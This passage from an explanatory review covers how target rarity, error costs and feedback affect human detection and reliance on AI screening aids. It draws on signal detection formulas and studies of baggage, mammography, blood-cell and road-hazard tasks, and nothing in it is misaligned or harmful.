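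Researchers could measure the criterion more cheaply by using harmless cases, which are plentiful at low prevalence. Suppose that observers find 84% of targets with 16% false alarms in a balanced task, so that d′ is 2. The researchers then run a low-prevalence task and find that the false-alarm rate has dropped to 2%. Rearranging the formula for d′ gives

z(H) = d′ + z(F) = 2 − 2.05 = −0.05

which corresponds to a hit rate of about 48%. The researchers have estimated the share of rare targets that people find without having to collect many rare targets.

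The estimate assumes that the bell curves for targets and harmless cases are equally wide, which may be wrong. *Disease prevalence and the index of detectability* (Kundel, 2000) surveyed 12 studies of lung cancer detection, with prevalences from 0.9 to 476 cancers per 1,000. When d′ was calculated assuming equal widths, it fell from 3.9 at low prevalence to 1.4 at high prevalence. Kundel suggested that this assumption caused the fall. Equal widths give a straight line with a slope of 1 on a graph of z(H) against z(F). He proposed a slope of about 0.6, which means that the evidence varies more among cancers than among healthy cases.

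With a slope of 0.6, the observers in the example would find 64% of rare targets instead of 48%. The usual formula would put their d′ at 2.4, although they could distinguish targets from harmless cases no better than before. Researchers can estimate the slope if participants give confidence ratings in the balanced task, but not if they only answer "present" or "absent" under one set of conditions.

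The slope probably does not explain all of Kundel's result. Even if the false-alarm rate fell from 50% to 0.1%, a slope of 0.6 would raise the calculated d′ by only about 1.2, or half the difference between the highest and lowest values. The studies may also have differed in their patients, their readers or how visible the cancers were.

When researchers check the slope, a balanced task can help them predict how well people will search on their own. Researchers need more evidence to predict how people will use AI advice, because a stable d′ does not show whether people will keep checking cases the AI has cleared.

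### Rarity and cost can cancel out

Balanced experiments usually depart from screening work in two ways, by making targets common and by counting both errors alike. Defenders can argue that these departures offset each other. The best criterion is c = ln β / d′, so it is zero whenever β = 1. Setting β to 1 in the earlier formula gives

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − p) / p

At 50% prevalence the right-hand side is 1, and at 1% it is 99. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, an ideal observer therefore uses the same criterion at 1% prevalence as in a balanced task where the two errors are equally bad, whatever the observer's d′.

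The same holds when the observer has an AI aid. At 1% prevalence, the ideal observer accepted only 42% of the aid's correct alarms when a miss and a false alarm were equally bad. When a miss was 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it accepted 98%, as in the balanced task.

Making an experiment more realistic in only one respect could therefore make it less useful. If a researcher made targets rare but still counted misses and false alarms equally, participants who maximised their score would miss most of the targets, which no airport would want its screeners to do.

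The rarity of targets and the greater cost of misses cancel exactly at only one ratio of costs. For breast screening, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women, a miss would have to be about 250 to 330 times as bad as a false alarm for the two to cancel. Errors in the ratio also matter, because the ratio affects how many targets an ideal observer would find. At 1% prevalence, an ideal observer with d′ = 2 would find 44% of targets if a miss cost 10 times as much as a false alarm and 98% if it cost 1,000 times as much.

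A more serious difficulty is that people do not set their criterion as the ideal observer does. Radiologists know that misses are worse than false alarms, yet they missed far more of Wolfe's test cancers at work than in the balanced session. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people recognise abnormal blood cells, found that both experts and novices adjusted their criterion to prevalence only when they received feedback. Whether higher rewards for finding targets can offset rarity has to be tested in experiments, because it cannot be worked out from the formula.

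The formula also leaves out the quitting threshold, because it treats the evidence in each case as given. Even when the costs cancel the effect of rarity on the best criterion, most of the example aid's alarms at 1% prevalence are still false. The ideal observer would act on most of those alarms anyway, but a tired screener might start to ignore them.

### Testing a mechanism

Some experiments are meant to test a theory rather than predict error rates at work. The psychologist Douglas Mook, in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), objected to critics who dismiss research because its participants or setting are artificial. He argued that researchers are often testing what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, and that a result from an artificial setting can show what can occur even if it rarely does. In *Beyond External Validity* (1983), Calder, Phillips and Tybout similarly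 argued that external validity, or how far findings apply outside a study, matters less when researchers want to test a theory.

Suppose the theory is that people follow wrong advice because they never form their own opinion. Then they should follow less of it if they must answer before seeing the AI's advice. A balanced experiment can test this prediction by randomly assigning people to answer first or not, and it will produce enough wrong advice for the test.

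Critics of balanced tasks use the same kind of reasoning. Wolfe and Van Wert tested very high prevalence, which screeners do not encounter, because it helped them distinguish the two thresholds. Much of the evidence for the low-prevalence effect comes from volunteers looking for tools in artificial images.

Mook added that an artificial setting can strengthen a generalisation. If participants accept an AI's wrong "clear" verdicts when half of the cases contain a target and they have strong reason to keep looking, they are unlikely to be more careful when targets are rare and "clear" verdicts are nearly always right.

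Laboratory researchers have also questioned whether an experiment must look like the outside world. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), which draws on research into aggression, argues that what matters is the meaning participants give to the situation, and that only evidence can show whether a result generalises. Critics of balanced tasks can accept both points and still object, because prevalence changes what an alarm means and how much reason a participant has to keep searching.

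Mook's defence also applies only if researchers do not use their results to predict behaviour elsewhere. A paper that tests a mechanism in a balanced task and then recommends an interface for airports makes such a prediction, so Brunswik's complaint about a double standard applies to it.

Suppose an experiment finds that a new interface makes people 20 percentage points less likely to accept the AI's false alarms but 10 points more likely to accept its misses. Assume that these effects are the same at any prevalence and that the person's first answer was right in every case where the AI was wrong. With the example aid, 10,000 cases would then give these results:

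| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| AI misses | 500 | 10 |
| AI false alarms | 500 | 990 |
| Extra targets missed with the new interface | 50 | 1 |
| False alarms avoided with the new interface | 100 | 198 |
| Cost of a miss, in false alarms, above which the interface does harm | 2 | 198 |

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the interface makes outcomes worse in the balanced task but better at 1% prevalence. The experiment could correctly measure how the interface changes people's behaviour and still lead an airport to reject an interface that would help it.

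## The case that the decision problem must be specified first

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers may call a decision biased only if they gave participants enough information to work out, at least in principle, which decision was best. Most of the experiments on AI-assisted decisions that they examined did not give participants that information. They therefore question an assumption shared by both sides of the dispute over balanced tasks, that an experiment can at least show whether its own participants relied on an AI too much.

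In one of their examples, a participant sees a weather forecast and takes an umbrella, but the simulated day turns out dry. A researcher who compares the choice with the weather would record a mistake. Hullman and colleagues would instead ask whether taking the umbrella had the best expected payoff given the forecast, and whether the researcher had told the participant the payoffs. By the same reasoning, a screener who searches a harmless bag may have made the right decision.

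### The parts of a decision problem

Hullman and colleagues draw their definition from statistical decision theory and information economics. The table applies it to baggage screening.

| Part | Meaning | In baggage screening |
|---|---|---|
| States | The facts that might be true | The bag holds a weapon or it does not |
| Prior probabilities | How likely each state is before any evidence | The share of bags that hold a weapon |
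| Signals | What the participant sees, and how often each signal occurs in each state | The X-ray image and the AI's verdict, with their error rates |
| Actions | The answers available | Search the bag or clear it |
| Scoring rule | The payoff for each action in each state | Points lost for a missed weapon or a needless search |

Let π(v, θ) be the probability that signal v and state θ occur together. After seeing the signal, a rational agent gives each state the probability

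q(θ) = π(v, θ) / Σ π(v, θ′)

where the sum covers all the possible states. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected score. The best-criterion formula given earlier is a special case, with two states, two actions and no cost for correct answers.

Hullman and colleagues show why the scoring rule matters with the example of booking a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns 0.5 if the flight is on time and loses 1 if it is late. Declining loses 0.5 if the flight is on time and earns 0.8 if it is late. With these payoffs, a person should decline whenever the chance of delay exceeds about 36%. If both errors lost the same amount and both correct answers earned the same amount, the threshold would be 50%, and declining a flight with a 40% chance of delay would become a mistake.

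Once the decision problem is fully specified, researchers can distinguish four ways of falling short of the rational agent. A screener might misjudge how common weapons are (prior loss), fail to take in what the image or the verdict shows (receiver loss), combine the evidence with the base rate incorrectly (updating loss), or reach the right probability and still choose the wrong action (optimisation loss). Participants may misunderstand the instructions, which could contribute to any of these losses.

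### How many experiments qualify

Hullman and colleagues applied this standard to 46 of the studies that Lai and colleagues had surveyed, published between 2018 and 2021. Seven dealt only with perceptions or matters of taste, such as music recommendations. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as relying on the AI too much or too little.

| Did participants have enough information to find the best decision? | Studies |
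|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Yes, in some conditions | 3 |
| No | 25 |
| The paper gave too little detail to tell | 4 |

Only 10 of the 39 studies (26%) therefore qualified in at least one condition. If all four unclear studies also qualified, the figure would rise to 36%.

Many studies also paid participants by one rule and judged them by another. Only seven used the same rule for both throughout, and 14 paid a flat fee. Some researchers told participants how accurate the AI had been on one set of cases, then showed them cases on which its accuracy differed.

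The exact count is less certain than the general pattern. The two coders divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, so many of the classifications reflect one person's judgment. The sample also stops in 2021, and practice may have changed since.

Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary experiment in which 500 people each look at 20 flights and decide whether to book each one. An AI that is 80% accurate predicts delays, and participants lose 50 cents for each error. Those who also see explanations of the AI's predictions follow its wrong advice more often, so the imagined researchers conclude that explanations promote over-reliance. But the participants never learn how often flights are delayed. They see the AI's confidence in each prediction, without being told whether those scores are accurate for predictions of delay and predictions of punctuality separately.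 When delays are rare, confidence scores that are right on average can be much too high for predictions of delay.

The choice of benchmark has also reversed the conclusion of a real experiment. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman reanalysed a study by Fogliato and colleagues that tested whether people should make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Fogliato's team had concluded otherwise, but when the benchmark was a rational agent, people who decided first came closer to the appropriate level of reliance than people who saw the recommendation first. They were not necessarily better at telling which recommendations to follow.

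### One screening task, two versions

Suppose participants look at X-ray images of bags and answer "search" or "clear". Their first answers catch 84% of weapons and wrongly flag 16% of harmless bags. They then see the verdict of the aid from the earlier examples and may change their answer. The aid flags 90% of weapons and 10% of harmless bags. Assume that the aid's errors are unrelated to the participants' errors, and that each first answer captures all the information the participant got from the image.

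In the specified version, the researcher tells participants that one bag in a hundred holds a weapon and gives them both sets of error rates. Participants lose 10 points for missing a weapon and 1 point for a needless search.

A participant who first answers "clear" and then sees an alarm should stick with "clear". The odds of a weapon start at 1 to 99. The alarm multiplies them by 90/10, or 9, and the participant's own answer multiplies them by 16/84, or about 0.19, so the chance of a weapon is about 1.7%. Clearing the bag therefore loses 0.17 points on average, and searching it loses 0.98. Someone who regularly switches is over-relying on the alarms and loses about 0.8 more points on average each time. Switching is over-reliance even if a particular bag holds a weapon.

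In the unspecified version, the researcher says only that the AI is 90% accurate and asks participants to do their best. They must guess the prevalence and the payoffs, so the best answer depends on their guesses.

| What the participant assumes | Chance of a weapon | Expected loss from clearing | Expected loss from searching | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% prevalence, equal costs | 63% | 0.63 | 0.37 | Search |
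| 1% prevalence, a miss costs 10 times as much | 1.7% | 0.17 | 0.98 | Clear |
| 1% prevalence, a miss costs 100 times as much | 1.7% | 1.70 | 0.98 | Search |

Suppose three participants each hold a different one of these assumptions, all switch to "search", and the bag is harmless. The common measures would count all three switches as over-reliance. But two of the participants made the best choice for the problem they thought they were solving, and the researcher cannot tell which two.

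The specified version also shows that accepting wrong advice can be rational. If a participant first answers "search" and the aid then returns "clear", the chance of a weapon is about 0.6% at 1% prevalence. The participant should accept the verdict unless a miss is at least 170 times as bad as a needless search. If a miss is only 10 times as bad, a rational participant would let through every weapon that they had spotted and the aid had missed. Their relative self-reliance on those cases would be zero, the worst possible score. An airport would rightly be alarmed, but the fault would lie with the payoffs rather than the participant's reasoning.

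### Over-reliance as base-rate neglect

Hullman and colleagues offer a way to identify mistakes, but do not claim that people typically make any one of them. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues propose in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that over-reliance is a form of base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging how likely it is in a particular case. On this account, users mistake the AI's reliability for the probability that its verdict is right.

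In an example borrowed from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a recruiter reads an impressive CV and predicts that the candidate will stay in a management job for more than three years, without asking how many managers in that field stay that long. An AI's verdict can take the place of the CV. To judge the verdict properly, a user needs the AI's hit rate (which machine-learning researchers call recall), its false-alarm rate and the prior probability.

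People can neglect the base rate in two ways. They may initially treat all the possibilities as equally likely, or they may confuse the hit rate with the probability that an alarm is right. In the earlier mammography example, only about 7% of the test's alarms were right. Someone who thought cancer and health equally likely beforehand would put that figure at 89%, while someone who confused it with the hit rate would say 80%. In Hullman and colleagues' terms, the first mistake is a prior loss and the second an updating loss.

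A balanced experiment would completely hide the first mistake. When half of the cases contain a target, people who ignore the base rate and assume equal chances are still correct about the odds. If Mikhaylova and colleagues are right, balanced tasks remove the conditions in which this kind of over-reliance appears.

Base-rate neglect explains misplaced trust in alarms better than misplaced trust in "clear" verdicts. At 1% prevalence, the example aid's "clear" verdicts are right 99.9% of the time, but a user who ignored the base rate would think they were right 90% of the time. That should make people check cleared bags more than they need to, so it does not explain why someone would let through a weapon that the AI had missed. People also do not ignore rarity altogether, since Wolfe's observers became less willing to report tools as tools became rarer.

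To counter the neglect, Mikhaylova and colleagues propose an interface that first asks users for their own prediction and its probability. It then shows the AI's verdict, along with the AI's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and calculates the combined probability. Users can move a slider to see how the result changes with their starting estimate. The design builds on *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), in which participants estimated the probability that a defendant was guilty. Mikhaylova and colleagues' workshop paper presents a prototype but no experiment on whether it reduces over-reliance.

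In *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, the same team (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2026) later reanalysed a study of forensic decision-making. They concluded that the biased reasoning may arise case by case rather than from a stable tendency of the person.

That conclusion passes the test set by Hullman and colleagues only if the original participants knew the system's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and were either given a prior or able to record their own before seeing the system's verdict. With a recorded prior, the researchers could calculate what each participant should have believed afterwards. Any difference between that and what the participant did believe would be an updating loss, even if the prior was a poor guess.

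Without that information, participants may have assumed different base rates for different cases and reasoned correctly from each one. Their answers would then look biased in some cases and not in others, so the reanalysis could not establish base-rate neglect.

Mikhaylova and colleagues also suggest that making an AI more accurate could worsen over-reliance. The mammography figures show that this depends on which kind of accuracy improves. If the test's hit rate rose from 80% to 99% and its false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, the share of correct alarms would rise only from about 7% to 9%. A user who mistook the hit rate for that share would then overestimate it by 90 percentage points instead of 73. If instead the hit rate stayed at 80% and the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, about 45% of alarms would be correct, and the user's error would shrink to 35 points.

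Better measures of over-reliance would help only partly. *How Do We Measure Over-Reliance?* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and Malizia, 2026) expresses the existing measures as probabilities and calculates them all on one synthetic dataset, which clarifies what each one captures. But a measure based only on who was right cannot show what a participant had reason to believe.

### Realism and the wrong prevalence

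Real screeners seldom receive a base rate or a table of payoffs. Radiologists learn from years of cases how rare cancer is, and nobody tells them how many false alarms a missed tumour is worth. An experiment that states both may therefore be less realistic than one that omits them, and participants may treat it as an arithmetic exercise.

Hullman and colleagues reply that online volunteers guess when a study does not tell them how rare threats are or how serious a miss is. A vague task does not give them a screener's experience or fear of missing a bomb. The researcher ends up judging how well their guesses match an answer they were never told.

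Researchers can describe the base rate in words instead of giving a number. Von Felten and colleagues suggest terms such as "very often" and "rarely", because people struggle with the calculations. Their participants decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Someone who knows only that dengue is rare can tell that it should be chosen less often than a cold, but not how strong the evidence must be before dengue becomes the better answer. Words can therefore help researchers detect complete neglect of base rates, but not measure partial neglect.

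Hullman and colleagues also allow researchers to convey the probabilities through labelled examples or feedback. This is closer to how people learn at work, but when targets are rare, participants need to see many cases.

Researchers may not need exact payoffs to identify the best answer. In the example above, a participant who first answered "clear" should follow the alarm whenever a miss is more than about 58 times as bad as a needless search. A researcher therefore only needs to be confident that the true ratio is well above 58. The participants still need to know that the ratio is that high.

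A more basic limitation is that a fully specified problem can be the wrong one. Suppose a researcher tells participants the error rates, that half of the bags hold weapons, and that every error loses one point. The experiment passes the test and can show whether people over-relied on the AI in that task. But we may still learn little from it about an airport, for the reasons that critics of balanced tasks give.

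Hullman and colleagues accept that extrapolating from an experiment to the real world "will always be a leap of faith". They describe a study of election forecasts in which participants choose whether to vote, although their votes have no effect on the simulated result. Charging for each vote and explaining how the simulation works would make the problem well defined, but anyone who understood it would never vote, so the experiment would measure confusion instead of political engagement.

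An experiment can be useful even if it doesn't fully specify the decision problem. Researchers can find out whether an AI reduces misses by randomly assigning people to work with or without it, even if participants never learn the base rate or the payoffs. But they cannot conclude that participants who missed targets reasoned badly. An airport that wants to predict how many weapons will get through should therefore make realistic prevalence its first concern. It needs a fully specified problem when it wants to know whether its screeners are misusing the AI or responding sensibly to their incentives.

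## Does rarity itself cause the misses, or does feedback?

In many laboratory searches, the computer shows participants after every image whether they were right, but airport screeners get no such feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals and fake identity cards, calls this feedback impossible in real security work, because nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known.

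Feedback reveals how rare targets are. Someone who keeps answering "absent" and being told "correct" soon learns that there is little to find. If people miss rare targets only because of this feedback, laboratory studies exaggerate the danger in real work, and the criticism of balanced tasks is much weaker. That criticism mostly holds if people also miss rare targets without feedback.

Feedback seems to change people's criterion for answering rather than their ability to see targets. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports two experiments with 518 adults, about half of whom received feedback after every trial. The feedback reduced their bias towards one answer but did not change their sensitivity.

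### The pooled evidence

Caruso and colleagues screened 1,948 articles for experiments that compared search at low prevalence (1–30%) with search at medium prevalence (40–60%). They found 62 usable comparisons in 29 publications. For each, they subtracted the criterion at low prevalence from the criterion at medium prevalence and expressed the result as Hedges' g, a difference in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. A negative g means observers demanded more evidence when targets were rare.

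| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in criterion (g) | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 |
| Difference in sensitivity, d′ (g) | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Added to the criterion difference by feedback after every trial | −0.97 | −1.86 to −0.08 |
| Added by feedback after each block of trials | 0.14 | −0.27 to 0.55 |
| Added by each extra percentage point between the two prevalences | −0.054 | −0.096 to −0.013 |

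A g of −1.80 is very large. If criteria follow a bell curve, the average observer at low prevalence is stricter than about 96% of observers at medium prevalence. Results varied a lot between studies, and the researchers expect 95% of future studies to find a g between −3.50 and −0.10. A new experiment could find a tiny shift or one nearly twice the average, but should rarely find a shift in the opposite direction.

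Feedback after every trial made the shift larger. The paper does not give separate averages for experiments with and without feedback, but we can estimate them roughly. Of the 62 comparisons, 34 had no feedback, 22 had feedback after every trial and six had feedback after each block. If all 62 counted equally, a difference of −0.97 and an overall average of −1.80 would imply a g of about −1.5 without feedback and −2.4 with it. Most of the shift would then remain without feedback.

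The estimate for feedback is much less certain than the one for rarity. Its confidence interval only just excludes zero. The researchers ran 24 regressions to look for influences on the results and found two significant ones, when chance alone would produce about one. They also compared results across studies that may have differed in more than feedback. All six comparisons with block feedback came from one publication, so they provide little evidence on whether delayed feedback is harmless.

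There are also signs that the overall shift is overestimated. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts (p = 0.013 on a standard test for this pattern), as would happen if small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are the likelier cause, and argue that unpublished results could hardly overturn so large an effect. That argument supports the direction of the shift well, but not its exact size. The team was also able to analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects it identified, because the other papers reported too little data.

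For screening, the biggest gap in the evidence is the range of prevalences tested. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and the eligibility rules set a minimum of 1%, but cancers and weapons are rarer than that. How well the results apply below 1% depends on how the shift varies with prevalence. Caruso and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship in percentage points. If that holds below 1%, going from 1% to 0.1% widens the difference in prevalence by only 0.9 points and adds about 0.05 to the shift, so screening would look much like a 1% experiment. But in the phone game that Mitroff and Biggs analysed, each tenfold drop in an item's frequency increased misses by about the same amount.

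### When a rare category widens

Without feedback, rarity can even have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer in one condition and kept their frequency stable in the other. Participants who saw fewer blue dots began to call some purple dots blue, while the others kept to their original standard.

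The researchers named this prevalence-induced concept change. They warned some participants that blue dots would become rarer, told others to be consistent, and paid some for consistency, but participants' category of blue still widened. The effect was the same whether blue dots became rare gradually or suddenly. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, participants became less willing to call a dot blue.

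The result also held for judgements of faces and research proposals. When threatening faces became rare in a series of 800, participants judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening. In another study, participants acted as members of an ethics board and reviewed 240 research proposals. They rejected more of the ambiguous proposals once clearly unethical ones became rare.

A radiologist who behaved like this would call more spots suspicious as cancer became rarer, raising more false alarms but missing fewer cancers. In the low-prevalence effect, people do the reverse. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether feedback explains the contradiction. People widened the rare category when they received no feedback, but narrowed it when they did, as in the low-prevalence effect.

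One explanation is that people try to balance their misses and false alarms. An observer with d′ = 2 and a neutral criterion errs on 16% of targets and 16% of harmless cases. With feedback on 100 cases, this observer would see eight misses and eight false alarms at 50% prevalence, but about three misses and 13 false alarms at 20% prevalence. An observer trying to even these out would start answering "present" less often. Without feedback, the same observer would notice only a long run of their own "absent" answers and might suspect that they were overlooking something.

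This kind of feedback also counts a miss and a false alarm as one error each. Participants who respond by raising their criterion are moving towards the policy that would be best if both errors were equally bad. Part of the laboratory effect may therefore be a sensible response to the experiment's scoring, which differs from how an airport scores its screeners.

Dots on a colour scale have no obvious boundary, whereas a gun is either in the bag or not. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reviews literature in which concept change is less consistent in tasks with clearer answers. It can still occur in such tasks. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for a letter T among Ls, with a target in 80% or 20% of the displays. With feedback, 106 participants missed more targets at the lower prevalence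 and gave up sooner when they found nothing. Without feedback, a separate group of 98 showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms when targets were rarer. So far this work is only a conference abstract, and it has no 50% condition to compare with other studies.

### Blood cells and road hazards

The study of blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that often indicate leukaemia, used real medical images and included people who classify them for a living. The 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists, judged 120 images at 50% prevalence and then 240 at 20%. They did this once with feedback after each answer and once without, in random order. Nobody told them how common the cells were.

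The averages in this table are calculated from the study's regression coefficients. A higher criterion means a stronger tendency to answer "not a blast cell".

| | Criterion at 50% prevalence | Criterion at 20% prevalence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, with feedback | −0.04 | 0.55 | +0.59 |
| Novices, without feedback | 0.45 | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| Professionals, with feedback | 0.01 | 0.27 | +0.26 |
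| Professionals, without feedback | 0.48 | 0.43 | −0.05 |

With feedback, novices raised their criterion more than twice as much as professionals did. At each group's average sensitivity, those changes would raise misses from about 36% to 60% for novices and from about 22% to 30% for professionals. Without feedback, neither group changed its criterion reliably.

Both groups were still biased towards answering "not a blast cell" throughout the blocks without feedback, even though that bias did not change. Among novices, it had carried over from earlier blocks. Novices who had already been through the feedback condition began the next balanced block with a criterion of 0.89, compared with 0.04 for those who had not, and they remained reluctant to answer "blast cell" even though blast cells had become common again. Wolfe found a similar carry-over in *How one block of trials influences the next*,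 a large online study of skin lesions published in 2022. Volunteers who had received feedback on a series with few diseased cases remained reluctant to call lesions diseased in the following series.

Professionals who began without feedback already leaned towards calling cells non-blasts, with a criterion of 0.37, even though half of the cells were blasts. The researchers suggest that these professionals expected blasts to be rare because of their training or work, though nobody knows how common blasts are in the images they normally see. If so, a balanced experiment with experts does not fully remove the effect of prevalence, because their experience still influences their answers.

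The result for road hazards is less clear. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed data in which drivers watched a third of a second of dashcam video and said whether it showed a hazard. (This is Benjamin Wolfe of the University of Toronto, not Jeremy Wolfe.) Another 48 drivers had rated the danger in every clip from 0 to 1, and Song and Wolfe used these ratings to estimate how dangerous a clip had to be for drivers to report a hazard half the time. The table shows how far that threshold rose when prevalence fell from 50% to 4%.

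| Feedback | Rise in the danger needed to report a hazard |
|---|---|
| After every answer | 0.30 |
| After every answer, with a chance to correct it first | 0.28 |
| Only after a missed hazard | 0.23 |
| None | 0.13 |

Removing feedback cut the rise in misses by more than half but did not eliminate it. Caruso and colleagues describe the low-prevalence effect in this study as appearing only with feedback. Without feedback, the increase in misses was indeed too small to be statistically significant within each quarter of the clips, but across all the clips the rise of 0.13 was significant (p < 0.001). Drivers showed no sign of concept change. Each version of the experiment had only 16 participants, so the ranking of the four conditions is more informative than the exact figures.

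Drivers who heard only about missed hazards still became much stricter about what they called a hazard. This is hard to explain if people are reacting to reports of false alarms, since these drivers received none. But they could have worked out that silence after a "no hazard" answer meant they were right, and so learned how rare hazards were.

In another version, the threshold was 0.32 higher at 1% prevalence than at 10%. The rise was about the same as in the main experiment, even though the prevalences were only nine percentage points apart instead of 46. This fits much better with each tenfold drop in prevalence raising the threshold by the same amount than with a relationship that is linear in percentage points. It also gives a reason to expect worse performance at the prevalences found in screening than at 2–5%.

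### Knowing that targets are rare

People can be told that targets are rare, so they don't need feedback to learn it. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) begins by reanalysing two experiments in which students classified blast cells. Before each block, the students learned what share of the images would show blasts. They received feedback in practice but none in the main task. Misses still rose as blasts became rarer, and at 10% prevalence the students missed 51.1% of the blasts.

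Screeners and radiologists are in much the same position, because they know that weapons and cancers are rare without a computer reminding them. That knowledge probably explains why the radiologists in Wolfe's clinical study missed so many of the inserted cancers, even though nobody told them after each case whether they were right. It may also explain why the pooled experiments without feedback seem to show a large shift while the blast-cell study showed none. People searching for a T among Ls can be fairly sure of most of their answers, so they can judge for themselves how often targets appear, whereas a novice looking at ambiguous cells cannot.

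Epping and colleagues also examined whether a second opinion would help. They took seven students' answers for each image and counted the majority as the answer of the group. In most conditions the group made fewer errors than its members, but at 10% prevalence it missed more blasts than the average student did. The reason is simple arithmetic. If three people each find a target with probability p, independently of one another, the majority finds it with probability

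p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is less than p whenever p is below one half. Adding more people then makes matters worse. Extra readers cannot be relied on to cancel out a bias that they share.

### Changing the feedback on a labelling platform

Most of these experiments changed the prevalence of the cases. In their main study, Epping and colleagues kept prevalence fixed and changed the feedback instead. They used DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Companies then use the labelled images to train AI systems. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with Centaur Labs, the company behind the app.

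The 290 participants judged whether images showed blast cells. Two thirds of the images represented unlabelled production data and came without feedback, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third had known answers, which the app revealed after each response and used to rank the contestants. The researchers randomly divided the app's users into four groups. Blasts appeared in 20% of the images with feedback for two groups and in 50% for the other two. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability on a slider.

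When the feedback images matched the true prevalence, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the images without feedback and wrongly flagged about 10–15% of the harmless cells. Balanced feedback reduced misses and increased false alarms, bringing the two error rates much closer together, even though the share of blasts among the images without feedback had not changed.

The design does not completely isolate the effect of feedback. In the balanced groups, blasts appeared in 50% of a third of the images and 20% of the rest, so participants saw them 30% of the time overall, compared with 20% in the other groups. Prizes also depended only on the images with feedback, which participants could not recognise in advance. The best way to win the balanced contest was therefore to treat every image as having a 50% chance of showing a blast. The results do not show whether participants were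 learning a false base rate or responding sensibly to the prizes.

The probability answers allowed the researchers to correct, or recalibrate, the labels afterwards. They replaced each stated probability p with f(p), where

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here β moves all the probabilities up or down, and α makes them more or less extreme. The researchers chose the values that best fitted the images with known answers, then applied them to the rest. They did this for each participant separately and for the average of nine participants' answers. The table gives results when 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, with any probability above 50% counted as "blast".

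| Labels | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, yes/no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Individuals, recalibrated | 58% | 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no | 28% | Not stated |
| Nine people, each recalibrated | about 55% | Below 3% |
| Nine people, recalibrated again as a group | 9% | 3% |

Recalibrating individuals made them miss more blasts, which is almost exactly what it should have done for someone who minds both errors equally. An observer who misses 37.5% of targets and raises false alarms on 12.5% of harmless cases has a d′ of about 1.47. At 20% prevalence, with both errors equally bad, the best criterion for that observer is ln 4 / 1.47, or about 0.94, which means missing 58% of the targets. Before the correction, the participants had been more willing to report a target than this criterion implies, as Wolfe's observers were with their tools. The problem is the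 50% cut-off, which is wrong wherever a miss is worse than a false alarm.

The second recalibration worked so well because averaging people's estimates understates their combined evidence. Suppose the base rate is 20% and three people, using independent evidence, each put the chance of a blast at 36%. Each has found some evidence for a blast, and together their evidence justifies a probability of about 74%, but their average is still 36%. In one of the study's datasets, about 75% of the images that the group rated between 29% and 43% were blasts. The correction moved many of these above 50% and recovered the missed blasts while adding few false alarms.

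AI systems trained on the labels mostly reproduced their errors. Systems trained on the yes/no labels from the 20% feedback condition missed 24% of blasts in new images, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels. In that condition, systems trained on the group-recalibrated labels missed the fewest blasts.

This evidence comes from a working platform with real but small rewards, and it covers only one task. The lowest prevalence in the study was 20%, far above that in screening. Every group received some feedback, so the study cannot show what happens without it. The contestants had also chosen to take part.

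### How laboratories can mislead in both directions

Experiments that give feedback after every answer probably exaggerate how reluctant people become to report rare targets at work. In the road-hazard data, feedback more than doubled the rise in the threshold for reporting a hazard. Researchers should therefore not use miss rates from such experiments as direct predictions of misses at a checkpoint. They should still expect some extra misses, because people who know that targets are rare become more reluctant to report them even without feedback.

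When half of the cases in a task contain a target, participants have no rare targets to miss. If they also receive feedback, they are getting much the same treatment that Epping and colleagues used to reduce misses. The low miss rates in such experiments partly reflect conditions that an employer would have to create deliberately, for example by inserting known targets into the work.

Checkpoint screeners also get uneven feedback, because they learn about their false alarms but seldom about their misses. Song and Wolfe tested the opposite case, with drivers who heard only about their misses. If people do try to balance the errors they know about, feedback on false alarms alone could make them less willing to raise an alarm than the full feedback given in the laboratory does. Laboratory studies would then understate the effect for screeners.

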